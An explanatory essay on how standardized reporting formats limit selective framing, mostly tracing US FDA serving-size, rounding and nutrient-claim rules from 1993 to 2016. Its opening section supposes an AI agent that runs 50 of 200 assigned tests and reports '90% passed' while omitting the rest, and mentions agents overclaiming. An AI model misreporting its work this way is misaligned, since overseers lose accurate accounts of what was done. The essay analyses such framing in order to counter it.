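# Standardized Reporting Formats as a Check on Selective Framing: Food Labels and AI Self-Reports

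## How can a true report mislead, and what does a fixed format change?

Selective framing means giving a misleading impression with true statements, by choosing the unit, the total or the comparison, or by leaving something out. A standardized reporting format limits those choices by fixing in advance which facts an author must report and how to express them. A familiar example is the nutrition label on packaged food in the United States, where rules dating from the early 1990s tie claims such as "low sodium" to a set amount of each food. AI developers and AI systems now also write reports on their own work, and the same kind of format could in principle apply to those reports.

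Those AI reports are status reports, evaluation summaries and model cards. A status report is an agent's account, written during or after a task, of what it did and what remains undone. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as file readers, search and code execution, and its harness is the software that runs and records its tool calls. An evaluation summary is a developer's or outside tester's short account of how a model scored on tests. A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its uses, limits and test results. People often call long model cards system cards.

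In selective framing, every statement is true but the reader draws a wrong conclusion. It differs from lying, where the speaker says something they believe is false, and from honest error, where the speaker says something false that they believe is true. The definition leaves out intention. A marketing department that picks a flattering total usually knows what it is doing, while an AI agent's intention in choosing a total is hard to establish, but the reader ends up with the same wrong idea in both cases. Agents also overclaim, which means they make statements that their own record of actions contradicts, but those statements are false and so fall outside the definition.

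### Four moves, with one example

Suppose a programmer assigns an agent 200 software tests. The agent runs 50 and stops, with 45 passing and 5 failing. It reports that "90% passed," which is true of the tests it ran (45/50). It is also true that 22.5% of the assigned tests passed (45/200).

The two figures differ only in their denominator. The software passed 90% of the tests the agent ran, which is 22.5% of the tests assigned. A programmer who sees only "90%" will probably think the job is nearly done, although the agent never ran three-quarters of the tests. A programmer who sees only "22.5%" could wrongly conclude that the software is broken. Had the agent run every test, the pass rate could have been anywhere from 22.5%, if the other 150 tests all failed, to 97.5%, if they all passed. Neither percentage is the honest one by itself, so the programmer needs the counts: 200 tests assigned,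 50 run, and 45 passed.

The choice of threshold can change the numerator of a rate. Suppose an agent runs 50 tests and 45 pass, 9 of them only on a second attempt. The pass rate is 90% if "passed" means "passed at some point", but 72% (36/50) if it means "passed first time". Rounding can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. If 199 of 200 tests pass, the rate is 99.5%, which rounds to 100% and hides the one failure, which may be an important one.

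An agent can change the impression a true figure gives by choosing what to compare it with. Suppose the current version of the software passes 45 of 50 tests. If yesterday's version passed 30 of the same tests and last month's passed 48, the agent can truthfully report either an improvement of 15 or a decline of 3.

The remaining method is plain omission. The agent might write "45 tests passed" without giving a percentage or mentioning the 5 failures and the 150 tests it never ran. It has not claimed that the work is complete, but it has left the programmer to discover what is missing. Omission tends to accompany the other methods, because "90% passed" misleads only when the report leaves out the total of 200 tests.

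### The lean and fat beef experiment

A true figure can sway readers even when they could easily work out the missing one. In *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, Levin and Gaeth (1988) asked consumers to rate several qualities of ground beef labelled either "75% lean" or "25% fat". The labels describe the same meat, but consumers rated it more favourably when the label gave the lean percentage.

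Levin and Gaeth also varied whether people tasted the meat, and when. Godi (2019), in *Beyond Nudging*, a law-journal study of food labelling, quotes the result: the label made the largest difference to people who never tasted the beef, a smaller one to people who tasted it after seeing the label, and the smallest to people who tasted it before. Levin and Gaeth explained the pattern with an averaging model. On this account a person's judgement is a weighted average of the impressions available. In simplified form,

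judgement = *w* × (impression from the label) + (1 − *w*) × (impression from the taste),

where *w* is the weight on the label, between 0 and 1. Without tasting, *w* is 1 and the label decides everything. If the two labels alone would put ratings two points apart, and tasting gets equal weight, the gap shrinks to one point. It does not reach zero unless people stop giving the label any weight at all. The equivalent for a status report would be a programmer who runs the tests personally before or after reading it. Nobody in the beef experiments was reading about software, so that extension is a guess, but if it holds, the people most exposed to a report's framing are those who rely on it instead of checking. Sparing people the checking is most of what a status report is for.

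The basic effect has held up well in later work, at least for opinions. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2002), in *A New Look at Framing Effects*, gave each of 102 participants both the positive and the negative wording, a week apart, and still found a reliable effect of this type, though some individuals showed none. Levin, Gaeth and colleagues (2001), in *How positive and negative frames influence the decisions of persons*, found it strong and almost identical in American and Australian samples. Levin and Lauriola, in *A New Paradigm For Studying The Economic And Behavioral Consequences Of Framing*, recount an earlier experiment in which people valued "80% lean" beef at 8 cents a pound more than "20% fat" beef. In a closer parallel to test results, people rate a basketball player's ability higher when they read about the share of shots made than when they read about the share missed (*Computational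 meaningfulness as the source of beneficial cognitive biases*).

Framing effects have limits. Braun, Gaeth and Levin (1997), in *Framing Effects with Differential Impact*, put chocolate in a realistic package, with a taste test, and described it as either "20% fat" or "80% fat-free". The wording affected only the women, to whom fat content mattered more. The broadest check is a meta-analysis of 25 articles on food by Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues (2021), *The effect of attribute framing on consumers' attitudes and intentions toward food*. A positive frame raised attitudes by about half a point on a seven-point scale (0.51) but had almost no effect on intentions, such as the intention to buy (−0.01). Dolgopolova, Li and colleagues looked for studies of actual behaviour and found none. Only five of the 25 articles compared fat with lean, non-fat or fat-free, and many of the rest contrasted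 a food's benefits with its drawbacks, which is different from stating one fact in two ways.

Godi ran the most direct recent retest of the beef labels. In June 2017, Godi asked about 800 American adults online, in four groups of about 200, how likely they were to buy several products, on a scale from 0 to 100. People were more willing to buy ground beef described as 80% fat-free than as 20% fat. The difference was statistically significant (t = −2.17) but small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The wording made no detectable difference for yogurt, and people were more willing to buy soup when it was described by its fat percentage. Flattering wording shifts what people think of a thing fairly dependably, but its effect on what they would do about it is much less dependable.

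The beef label is a milder case than the agent's "90% passed". Psychologists who study framing usually compare equivalent descriptions, where each figure implies the other. But the programmer who reads "90% passed" cannot calculate the 22.5%, because the report omits the number of tests assigned. The beef experiments therefore show that wording influences people even when nothing is hidden. They do not measure how much a hidden total would influence people, though the effect would probably be at least as large.

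### Is the reader making a mistake?

Levin (1987), in *Associative effects of information framing*, suggested that "lean" brings better associations to people's minds than "fat", and that these associations affect their judgement. A competing explanation, which gives readers more credit, is that they treat the choice of words as evidence, because speakers do not choose words at random. *Are framing effects reasonable* sets out two views. On one, only the objective content should count, and 85% lean is 15% fat whoever is talking. On the other, a listener may sensibly infer something from the speaker's choice to talk about lean.

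If the second explanation is even partly right, a fixed format helps by removing the hint in an author's choice of what to report. An author who volunteers "90% passed" hints that the work went well. A figure on a compulsory line headed "tests passed, as a share of tests assigned" carries no such hint, because every author has to fill it in. Readers can then take the figure at face value and compare it with other people's.

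A less strict remedy would let the author choose a frame but require its counterpart beside it. American meat regulators have tried this. According to Godi, the Department of Agriculture's Food Safety and Inspection Service announced in 1982 that a producer could print "95% fat free" if the label also carried a statement such as "contains 5% fat". A 2010 rule allows producers of ground beef and poultry to use paired "percent lean / percent fat" statements even on meat too fatty to count as "low fat".

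Printing both figures on a label fixes the omission, but readers may not give the added figure as much weight as the first. In Godi's survey, the order of the two figures made no difference, and across the products, answers to the paired label generally fell between those to the single ones. For ground beef, though, answers to the paired label differed significantly from those to "20% fat" but not from those to "80% fat-free". Godi also describes a small 1987 experiment in which students treated beef labeled with both figures much like beef labeled with only the flattering one. *Double Attribute Frames*, a dissertation on labels of this kind, reports a stable pattern of ratings across four experiments that raises questions about the standard associative explanation.

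### What a format can fix

A format has five parts that bear on the four moves. The table applies each to the invented test run.

| Part of the format | In the test example | Move it can block | What still gets past it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Required fields | Tests assigned, run, passed, failed, not run | Omission; also choosing the comparison, if a field names the baseline | Anything missing from the list |
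| Set denominator | Pass rate = passed ÷ assigned | Choosing the denominator | A total padded with trivial tests |
| Defined words | "Passed" means passed at the first attempt | Choosing a threshold | Undefined near-synonyms, such as "working" |
| Rounding rules | One decimal place; no rounding up to 100% | Choosing a rounding rule | Results that fall just inside a limit |
| Order and prominence | "Not run" on the same line as the pass rate | None alone; stops authors burying a required figure | Emphasis in free text around the form |

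Regulators have handled the phrase "percent fat free" in different ways. The meat regulators let producers use it with a companion figure, which is a required field. The Food and Drug Administration, which covers most other food, decided in 1993 to allow it only on products that met its definition of "low fat", a defined word with a threshold built in. The companion figure lets more producers use the phrase but leaves shoppers to weigh the claim themselves. The definition spares them that work, but a producer whose food has slightly too much fat to qualify can't use the phrase, even though it would be accurate.

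Two labels can disclose the same facts but differ in how likely readers are to notice them. In 1991 the Food and Drug Administration proposed that the amount of fat in a serving should appear "in immediate proximity" to any percent fat-free claim. Two years earlier, meat regulators had been less strict about "lean" ground beef, letting producers mark the claim with an asterisk and print the percentages elsewhere on the main panel of the package.

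Choosing the comparison is the hardest of the four moves to block, because no baseline is as obvious to require as the total number of assigned tests. A format can require the previous version's score on the same tests, but it cannot easily anticipate every rival, earlier date or easier task that an author might mention instead in the text around the form.

A fixed format does not by itself make any entry true. Someone can print "5% fat" on meat that is 12% fat and still follow the format. Some errors are visible in the report itself. In the example, the numbers of tests passed, failed and not run must add up to 200. But the true report (45 + 5 + 150) and a false one (195 + 5 + 0) both do, and an agent could write the false one without running a single extra test. Telling them apart requires something outside the report, such as the harness's record of which tests ran. Even so, an agent that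 reports only "90% passed" can omit the other 150 tests without stating anything false, whereas a line for "tests not run" forces it to disclose them, leave a visible blank, or enter a number that can be checked against that record.

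## How did food rules tie nutrition claims to a set amount of food?

Every nutrition figure on a package refers to an amount of food, and until the early 1990s American food companies largely chose that amount themselves. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced a standard nutrition format in 1973, but companies had to use it only if they made a nutrition claim or added nutrients to the food. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Front-of-Package Nutrition Rating Systems and Symbols* (2010), the format listed calories, protein, carbohydrate, fat and several vitamins and minerals for an "average or usual" serving. The FDA did not set a specific size for that serving.

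Over the next decade and a half, research on diet and disease made shoppers more interested in nutrition, and companies responded with claims that no regulator had defined, such as "extremely low in saturated fat". A company could make its product look better by shrinking the serving. *Industry Wary of FDA Proposal on Food Labels* (Los Angeles Times, November 1991) reported that some manufacturers called their sodas "low in sodium" because they counted half of a 12-ounce can as a serving, which halved the sodium figure. FDA commissioner David Kessler said that under his proposed rules a company could no longer "simply cut a piece of cake in half" and call it low-calorie.

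### The 1990 Act and the 1993 rules

The proposal followed from the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which became law in November 1990. A House committee had called the serving-size information on many foods "extremely misleading". The Act required nutrition labels on most packaged food and defined a serving as "an amount customarily consumed", expressed in a common household measure such as a cup or a slice. It also barred companies from describing the level of a nutrient in terms that the FDA had not defined.

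The FDA published its final rules on 6 January 1993. The rule on serving sizes, *Food Labeling; Serving Sizes* (1993), responds to about 700 public comments, roughly half of them from American food companies and their trade associations. Most companies that had commented on an earlier draft wanted to keep setting their own servings, perhaps within criteria from the FDA. "We know better how people eat," a spokesman for the Grocery Manufacturers Association told the Los Angeles Times. The FDA replied in *Food Labeling; Serving Sizes* (1991) that Congress had ordered it to set standards, and that how much of a food people eat does not generally depend on who made it.

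The FDA's companion rule on claims, *Food Labeling* (1993), settled what counts as a claim. One commenter argued that the Act covered only descriptions such as "low", so companies could freely state plain amounts, such as 50 mg of sodium. The FDA disagreed. A company may print the figure in the nutrition panel without further conditions, but the same figure elsewhere on the package is a claim and must follow the rules on claims. The FDA therefore regulated the choice to highlight a true number as well as the number itself.

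### How the FDA derives a reference amount

The serving-size rule depends on reference amounts, the FDA's estimates of how much of a food people customarily eat on one occasion. In 1993 the FDA set reference amounts for 139 product categories, such as 50 g for bread and 2 g for breath mints. Most are based on what people aged four and over eat, with separate amounts for baby and toddler foods. Some consumers asked for servings based on what women eat, because they worried that men's portions would be too large for them. The FDA replied that a serving size is not a recommendation.

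The estimates came mainly from two national surveys by the Department of Agriculture. The 1977–78 survey was almost 15 years old and missed many newer products, and the 1987–88 survey had an unusually low response rate. The FDA used both. Where the later survey suggested that people's habits had changed, the FDA looked for the same change in smaller surveys from 1985 and 1986, which covered only women aged 19 to 50 and children aged one to five. It used the later survey by itself only if the smaller surveys also showed the change.

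For each category, the FDA considered the mean, the median and the mode (the most common amount). Some commenters wanted it to use only the mode, but most food groups had at least two modes, and there was usually no good reason to prefer one. For honey, the 1977–78 survey gave a mean of 3.3 teaspoons and two modes, at one teaspoon and three. Commenters who put the median at two teaspoons asked for that as the reference amount. The FDA looked at both surveys and kept its original proposal of one tablespoon, which is three teaspoons. If it had agreed to two, every figure on a honey label would have fallen by a third. The FDA had to use a fair amount of judgement to decide what amount was "customarily consumed".

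The surveys were sometimes wrong. They suggested that people used two teaspoons of sugar at a time, but they had added together the sugar from several cups of coffee at one meal and assumed two teaspoons whenever someone did not give an amount. The FDA accepted that the estimate was too high and chose one teaspoon (4 g), partly because the industry had used that serving for over 12 years. The amount is now back to 8 g, according to *Reference amounts customarily consumed per eating occasion* in the eCFR, the government's online text of the regulation.

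When a food has more than one use, the FDA classes it by its main one. It treats milk as a drink, for example, and not as something to pour on cereal. The maker of Nutella, then an unfamiliar import, asked the FDA to class it with jam, at one tablespoon. But in the company's own survey of 157 people, 27% said their favourite way to eat it was with ice cream and only 8% said with bread. The FDA classed it as a dessert topping, at two tablespoons, which doubled every figure on the label. The survey was thin evidence of the main use, since people's favourite use of a food may not be their usual one. The FDA told the company that it could petition for a different category if it supplied data on how much people ate.

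The FDA gives a modified food, such as a "low calorie" version, the same reference amount as the original, so a company cannot create a new product category with a smaller portion. Makers of foods with extra air whipped into them objected. They said that with a reference amount of 85 g for waffles, the FDA would compare three airy waffles with two ordinary ones, and the airy ones would appear to have no fewer calories. They had no data to show that people would eat only two. But the FDA said one of the Act's aims was to encourage companies to develop more nutritious foods, and it compromised. If the air makes a food at least 25% less dense, the company may reduce the reference amount in proportion. A waffle that is 30% less dense has a reference amount of 60 g (85 × 0.7, rounded to the nearest 5 g). The company must keep records of its measurements and put a word such as "whipped" or "aerated"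 in the product's name.

A company that thinks its reference amount is wrong must petition the FDA to change it, using figures from a single survey that covers both its own product and the rest of the category. Data from companies changed some of the amounts before the rule became final. The FDA split hard candies into three categories because of one candy maker's survey, even though the survey covered only that company's brand.

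### From reference amount to serving size

Most reference amounts are in grams or millilitres, and the company has to convert them into a household measure. For loose foods such as cereal or flour, it uses the measure closest to the reference amount. For example, if 110 g of pancakes takes 40 g of dry mix, the serving is "1/3 cup (40 g)". For a cake or a pizza, the serving is a fraction of the whole, though the FDA ruled out sevenths because people find them hard to cut.

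For foods that come in units, the serving is normally a whole number of units. The table gives the FDA's examples of how the 1993 rule applies to sliced bread, which has a reference amount of 50 g.

| Weight of one slice | Share of reference amount | Serving size | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 g or less | 50% or less | The number of slices closest to 50 g | 2 slices (45 g) |
| Over 25 g but under 33.5 g | Over 50% but under 67% | One slice or two, as the company chooses | 1 slice (28 g) |
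| 33.5 g to just under 100 g | 67% to just under 200% | One slice | 1 slice (35 g) |
| 100 g or more | 200% or more | One slice, if a person could reasonably eat it at one sitting | None given |

An individually sold package that holds less than twice the reference amount normally counts as one serving. If the food's reference amount is 100 g or more, the company may choose between one serving and two when such a package exceeds 150% of that amount. The reference amount for soft drinks was then 8 fluid ounces, so a 12-ounce can held exactly 150% of it and had to count as one serving. Companies could no longer label half a can as a serving. The FDA set no minimum size for a single-serving package. A muffin that weighs 45% of the reference amount is one serving if the company sells it alone, but in a multipack the serving is two muffins.

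Serving sizes are therefore only roughly standard. Suppose the three breads in the table all contain 4 mg of sodium per gram. Their labels would show about 110 mg for the 28 g slice, 140 mg for the 35 g slice and 180 mg for the two thin slices. A shopper who looked only at sodium per serving would think the first bread was the least salty, though all three are equally salty. To work this out from the labels, the shopper would have to divide the sodium in each serving by the weight in brackets.

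### The case for 100 grams, and the other units

If labels gave sodium per 100 g, all three breads would show 400 mg. Many countries already used 100 g or 100 mL, and European rules required it. Foreign commenters and several American manufacturers urged the FDA to do the same, and they had a strong case. When every label uses the same base amount, shoppers can compare any two products directly. Grams per 100 g is also a percentage, so 8 g of fat per 100 g means 8% fat. The regulator doesn't need to survey what people eat or decide whether Nutella is a jam. The unit never goes out of date, and companies that trade across borders can print the same figures everywhere.

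The FDA's main answer was that the law did not allow it, because Congress had required figures per serving and had defined a serving as an amount people customarily eat. That settled the legal question but did not show that servings are better. The FDA's practical argument was that people eat many foods, such as butter, croutons and condiments, in much smaller amounts than 100 g. Suppose a mustard has 1,100 mg of sodium per 100 g, nearly four times as much as a soup with 300 mg. A 5 g teaspoon of the mustard contains only 55 mg, while a 245 g bowl of the soup contains 735 mg. Figures per serving are therefore more useful for adding up a day's sodium, though figures per 100 g are better for choosing between two breads.

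The FDA let companies print a second column of figures per 100 g or per ounce. For meals and main dishes, such as frozen dinners, the FDA's own rules for claims use the amount of a nutrient per 100 g instead of per reference amount.

Some companies and consumers wanted the set amount to be one ounce (about 28 g) for every food. They pointed out that few people measure out a serving, and that anyone could multiply a figure per ounce by the amount they ate. The FDA objected that one ounce is far from the usual portion of many foods and would distort claims. Yogurt might no longer qualify as "high calcium" and cake might qualify as "low calorie", because an ounce of either is so little food.

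Others suggested the diabetic exchange lists, which group portions of food that people with diabetes can swap for one another. Many people already knew these portions, but the portions were sized by calories and nutrients for people on a medical diet, so the FDA thought them unsuitable for describing what everyone else eats. In 1990 an Institute of Medicine committee had proposed relying mainly on the portions in official dietary advice. The FDA rejected this too, because the Act refers to what people eat, not what they should eat. There was also no single set of recommended portions, and many packaged foods, such as snacks and pickles, had none. The committee had also wanted a few broad food groups, but the usual portion of fruit alone ranged from 1.5 ounces of dried fruit to 10 ounces of watermelon.

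The most radical suggestion came from a company or trade group that thought people's portions vary too much for the surveys ever to produce a meaningful average. It proposed that the FDA set "reference nutrition units", which would give all competing products the same reasonable quantity without claiming to represent what people eat. The FDA replied that Congress wanted the quantity to be meaningful as well as uniform. It gave the example of breakfast cereals, which compete with each other but weigh from under 20 g to over 120 g per cup. People eat different weights of light and dense cereals, so a single weight for all of them could mislead.

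I think the commenter was partly right. Any fixed quantity that a company can't change will stop it from shrinking its own serving. The surveys serve a separate purpose, which is to make the figures relevant to an actual meal.

### What a claim has to pass

The regulations set a numerical limit for each permitted phrase. Under the eCFR's *Nutrient content claims for "good source," "high," "more," and "high potency"* and the sections that follow it, a food labeled "low sodium" can have at most 140 mg of sodium per reference amount, and one labeled "low fat" can have at most 3 g of fat. A food labeled "high" in a vitamin must have at least 20% of the recommended daily intake.

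In 1991 the FDA proposed that a food should have to meet the limit for both the reference amount and the serving on the label. Many commenters agreed. Others pointed out that a company could then make a claim on one size of container but not on another, even though the food inside was identical. The FDA accepted this objection. Under the final rule, most claims depend on the reference amount alone, and the company must add an explanation if the labelled serving does not meet the limit.

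A soft drink with 35 mg of sodium per 8 fluid ounces just meets the limit for "very low sodium". A 12-ounce can of it contains about 52 mg, but the 1993 rule still let the company call it "very low sodium" if it added the words "35 mg or less per 240 mL (8 fl oz)". The FDA conceded that shoppers might not readily understand this, and said it would run an education programme. For large containers, the final rule was therefore weaker than the proposal.

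Testing claims on a standard reference amount works much better for small packages. The FDA refused to test claims on the labelled serving alone because companies could then shrink servings to qualify. Its example was a half-ounce bag of potato chips. The whole bag counts as one serving, but the company can't use its small size to justify a "low sodium" claim, because the test uses the reference amount for chips. Only "free" claims still have to meet the limit for both the reference amount and the labelled serving. A "sodium free" food must have less than 5 mg of sodium in each.

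### The 50-gram test

Even an accurate reference amount can make a salty food look low in sodium if people eat only a little of it at a time. For "low" and "very low" claims, a food with a reference amount of 30 g or less, or two tablespoons or less, must therefore also meet the limit per 50 g.

Suppose a snack has 130 mg of sodium per 30 g, which is its reference amount, and the company sells it in 15 g bags.

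| Amount of food | Sodium | Compared with the 140 mg limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 g (the bag, and so the labelled serving) | 65 mg | Under, but this amount is not part of the test |
| 30 g (the reference amount) | 130 mg | Passes |
| 50 g | 217 mg (130 × 50 ÷ 30) | Fails |

The company cannot call the snack "low sodium" unless it cuts the sodium to 84 mg per 30 g (140 × 30 ÷ 50). In effect, the 50 g test limits concentration to 2.8 mg of sodium per gram of food. So although the FDA rejected a uniform weight for the nutrition panel, many of the claims on small-portion foods depend on one.

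The 30 g cut-off produces some odd results. In the current eCFR table, the reference amount is 30 g for cookies and 40 g for brownies. If a cookie and a brownie each contain 3.2 mg of sodium per gram, the brownie has 128 mg per reference amount and qualifies as "low sodium" with no further test. The cookie has only 96 mg per reference amount but fails because it has 160 mg per 50 g. "High" claims have no 50 g test and don't need one, because a small reference amount makes it harder for a food to reach 20% of the daily intake.

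### What has to appear beside a claim

Some claims oblige the company to print another fact as well, because tying a claim to a fixed amount of food does not stop the company from leaving out other relevant information. If a company advertises a food as high in fibre and the food is not low in fat, the eCFR text requires the amount of fat right next to the claim, in type at least half as large. Shoppers may reasonably take "sugar free" to mean low in calories, so a company that uses the phrase on an ordinary-calorie food must add a warning such as "not a reduced calorie food". If a food is naturally low in something, the claim has to cover every brand, as in "fresh spinach, a low sodium food", so that one company cannot take credit for a property of all spinach.

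The regulations also restrict the choice of comparison. To call a food "reduced sodium", a company must show that it has at least 25% less sodium than a suitable comparison food. It must name that food and give the percentage next to the claim, and print the sodium content of both foods. It can't make the claim if the comparison food is already low in sodium. A food can meet these rules without being low in sodium. One example in the regulations is a "lite" soy sauce with 500 mg per serving, against 1,000 mg in the regular version. A serving of the "lite" sauce still contains more than three times the 140 mg limit for "low sodium".

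## What loopholes remained, and which did later revisions close?

The 1993 rules stopped food companies from choosing their own serving sizes but left some loopholes. Small amounts of a nutrient could still round down to zero, and a company could still divide a bottle that one person would drink into two or more servings. The reference amounts also came from surveys of what Americans ate in the 1970s and 1980s. The FDA addressed several of these problems in 2016, when it revised the serving sizes and the nutrition panel together. It left others in place and made one worse for breath mints.

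### Rounding down to zero

Trans fat raises LDL ("bad") cholesterol. Most of the trans fat in packaged food used to come from partially hydrogenated (hardened) vegetable oil. The FDA left trans fat off the 1993 label because studies disagreed about its effects. Better evidence soon arrived, and the FDA proposed a separate line for trans fat in 1999 and required one in 2003. But according to the Institute of Medicine, companies can omit the line if a serving contains less than 0.5 g, unless they make a claim about trans fat.

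A food with 0.4 g of trans fat per serving can therefore show 0 g. Someone who eats five such servings in a day has eaten 2 g, though every label showed 0 g. The labeled amount can also depend on the size of each piece. Suppose a cookie dough is 1.5% trans fat. If the company bakes it as 10 g cookies, a serving is three cookies (30 g) with 0.45 g of trans fat, which the label shows as 0 g. If it bakes the same dough as 35 g cookies, a serving is one cookie with 0.53 g, which the label shows as 0.5 g.

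Rounding is reasonable for one serving of one food. When the FDA defined "free" claims, it chose levels close to the smallest amount that laboratories could reliably detect, and small enough not to matter in a person's diet. But these amounts can add up to a meaningful total when a person eats many servings of many foods.

The FDA kept the label's rounding rule but banned the main source of the hidden trans fat, partially hydrogenated oil. In 2015 it decided that the oil was no longer "generally recognized as safe", and it gave companies until June 2018 to stop adding it to most foods. Susan Mayne, who worked at the FDA at the time, cites the ban in *New Federal Definition of Ultra-processed Foods* (2026) as an example of what the agency must do when an ingredient is unsafe. Similar rounding rules still apply to calories, sugars and other fats.

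### Cooking spray and breath mints

Rounding matters most when the serving is tiny. The reference amount for cooking spray is 0.25 g. If the spray is pure oil, that amount has about 2.25 calories, and the label can show 0 calories and 0 g of fat. A 170 g can would hold 680 of these servings and about 1,530 calories.

During the 2016 revision, several people asked the FDA to raise the reference amount to a two-second spray. One of them had timed 15 people spraying a pan, who took one to three seconds and averaged 1.6. A common brand based its label on a one-second spray. The table shows what the label would list for each spray length, if one second releases 0.25 g of oil.

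| Length of spray | Oil | Calories | Figures on the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 second | 0.25 g | 2.25 | 0 calories, 0 g fat |
| 1.6 seconds | 0.4 g | 3.6 | 0 calories, 0 g fat |
| 2 seconds | 0.5 g | 4.5 | 0 calories, 0.5 g fat |
| 3 seconds | 0.75 g | 6.75 | 5 calories, 1 g fat |

A two-second serving would have ended the "fat free" claim, but the label could still have shown zero calories. The FDA refused to change the serving size because the national surveys had no data on cooking spray, and it did not trust a test of 15 people with no description of its method. Although oil is fat in any amount, the FDA also made the reasonable point that a cook often sprays a pan to make food for several people, so each of them may eat less than one second's worth.

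Under the rules for claims, cooking spray can be labeled "fat free" even though it has too much fat to be labeled "low fat". A food with a small reference amount must also meet the "low fat" limit per 50 g, and 50 g of oil contains 50 g of fat. The 50 g test does not apply to "free" claims.

The reference amount for breath mints is 2 g, and companies once had to declare the number of mints closest to that weight. A company petitioned for a separate reference amount of 0.5 g for very small mints. The FDA refused because there were few such products and its data still supported 2 g, but it changed the serving size on the label to one mint, whatever the mint weighs.

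Suppose a mint weighs 0.4 g and is almost pure sugar. Under the FDA's old rule, the serving was five mints, with 2 g of sugar. Under the new rule, it is one mint, so the nutrition label on the back of the package can show 0 g. The company still can't print "sugar free" on the front, because that claim must hold for the 2 g reference amount as well as for the serving on the label.

### Packages that one person finishes

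A 20-ounce bottle of soda holds 591 mL, which was 246% of the 240 mL reference amount in effect when the FDA (2014) proposed the revision. A company could label a package containing 200% or more of the reference amount as one serving if a person could reasonably finish it at one sitting, but it did not have to. If the bottle contained 65 g of sugar, a label based on 240 mL would show 26 g, and the buyer would have to notice the number of servings and multiply. The FDA encouraged companies to give figures for the whole package, but the Institute of Medicine found little evidence that many did.

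It took two FDA changes in 2016 to require a one-serving label on this bottle. The FDA raised the reference amount for soda to 360 mL, and it required companies to label any package below 200% of the reference amount as one serving. The second change ended the 1993 exception that let companies choose between one serving and two for some foods with large reference amounts.

| | Old serving rules | New serving rules |
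| --- | --- | --- |
| Reference amount 240 mL (bottle is 246%) | Company chooses | Figures for a serving and for the bottle |
| Reference amount 360 mL (bottle is 164%) | Company chooses | One serving: 65 g of sugar |

The FDA based the old exception for large reference amounts on its 1993 finding that the amounts people ate varied less for these foods, so few people would eat a double portion. When it checked newer surveys, it found almost no relationship between the size of the reference amount and how much people's intake varied. Commenters pointed out that this analysis had treated standard errors as standard deviations. When the FDA corrected the mistake, the correlation fell from 0.18 to 0.13, which slightly strengthened the agency's case.

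Some companies argued that they could best decide whether a package held one serving or two. The FDA replied that the exception existed only because data had once suggested that people ate these foods differently, not to give companies a choice. A 15-ounce can of soup, which companies usually labelled as "about 2 servings", now counts as one.

### The second column

The FDA chose a compromise for larger packages. If a package holds between 200% and 300% of the reference amount, the company must print two columns of figures, one for a serving and one for the whole package. The two columns cover people who finish the package as well as those who share it or save some for later. The same rule applies to a single large item inside a bigger package, such as a giant muffin.

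The FDA had originally proposed an upper limit of 400% of the reference amount. For almost every food, the 90th percentile of the amount eaten at one time, which nine out of ten eating occasions do not exceed, was within that limit. Food companies replied that the limit would produce absurd labels. A quart of milk is 400% of the reference amount, but the 90th percentile for milk was 181%. An eight-pack of frozen waffles would need a column for all eight, though the 90th percentile was about three waffles.

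The companies were right about these examples, because the few foods with a 90th percentile above 300% included mustard, horseradish and lemon juice, and these were a weak reason to relabel milk. The FDA cut the limit to 300%, which still covered 90% of eating occasions for about 91% of foods. It refused to lower it to 250%, because 18% of foods had a 90th percentile between 250% and 300%.

One commenter warned that companies could avoid a whole-package label by making the package slightly larger than 200% of the reference amount. The second column mostly prevents this, but the first column can still mislead someone who compares two products. Suppose a soup has 300 mg of sodium per 100 g and a reference amount of 245 g. A 480 g can is one serving, and its label shows 1,440 mg. A 500 g can is just over 200%, so its first column shows 740 mg for a serving and its second shows 1,500 mg for the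 can. A shopper who looks only at the first column will think the larger can has about half as much sodium. The FDA recognized the problem and let companies add a column for a smaller portion to packages between 150% and 200%, but it did not require one.

The second column also reduces the rounding problem. If a package holds three servings with 0.4 g of trans fat each, the first column shows 0 g, but the second has to show 1 g because the whole package contains 1.2 g. Companies calculate each column from the unrounded amounts. If they had to multiply the rounded figure instead, the second column would also show 0 g. One commenter complained that the columns would not always match, and gave the example of a candy with 55.5 calories from fat in one piece and 111 in two, which the label would show as 60 and 110. The FDA accepted such mismatches to keep the figures accurate.

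Companies can still influence the serving size through packaging. The FDA raised the reference amount for muffins from 55 g to 110 g, and one company asked about mini muffins it sold in 47 g pouches. Two pouches come closest to 110 g, so they would make one serving. But if the company prints a nutrition panel on each pouch, it can count each pouch as one serving and show half as many calories.

### Which reference amounts changed

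The FDA based the new reference amounts on national surveys from 2003 to 2008. Its general rule was to change an amount if the median in the new data differed from the 1993 figure by at least 25%. It also considered other factors, such as whether similar foods should have the same amount.

The 25% threshold avoids relabelling thousands of products over small changes in diet, but it leaves some labels noticeably out of date. One commenter calculated that the median portion of pizza was 169 g, 21% above the reference amount of 140 g. Because the increase was below the threshold, the FDA kept the old figure.

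Grouping foods together had a larger effect. Commenters pointed out that people now ate 1.5 cups of pasta with sauce, 50% more than the reference amount of one cup. The FDA agreed that consumption had risen, but pasta with sauce shared a category with flavoured rice and other mixed dishes, and portions of the most commonly eaten dishes in that category had not grown as much. The FDA kept one cup for the whole category so that shoppers could compare frozen meals from the same range. As a result, the label shows two-thirds of the calories in a typical plate of spaghetti.

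Too little data could also prevent a change. The median amount of powdered coffee creamer used had risen from 2 g to 4 g, but too few people in the survey had used it for the FDA to rely on the result. The FDA had enough data for sugar and doubled its reference amount to 8 g, which was also consistent with the older surveys.

For ice cream, the estimated portion size depended on how grams were converted to cups. The FDA converted each person's portion using that ice cream's density, got a median of 0.875 cups, and proposed a reference amount of one cup for tubs. A commenter instead divided the median weight, 116 g, by an average density of 148 g per cup and got 0.78 cups, or about three-quarters. The FDA eventually put tubs, bars and cones into one category and set the reference amount at two-thirds of a cup. A pint is two cups, so it now holds exactly 300% of the reference amount and only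 just qualifies for a second column.

Many people misunderstood the purpose of these changes. Commenters who took serving sizes as recommendations worried that larger ones would encourage people to eat more. Some suggested the term "typical serving" or a footnote. The FDA admitted that studies had found the same misunderstanding among consumers. But it kept the term "serving size" because the law uses it, declined to add the footnote, and promised an education campaign instead, as it had in 1993 for another confusing part of the label.

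### What the new amounts did to claims

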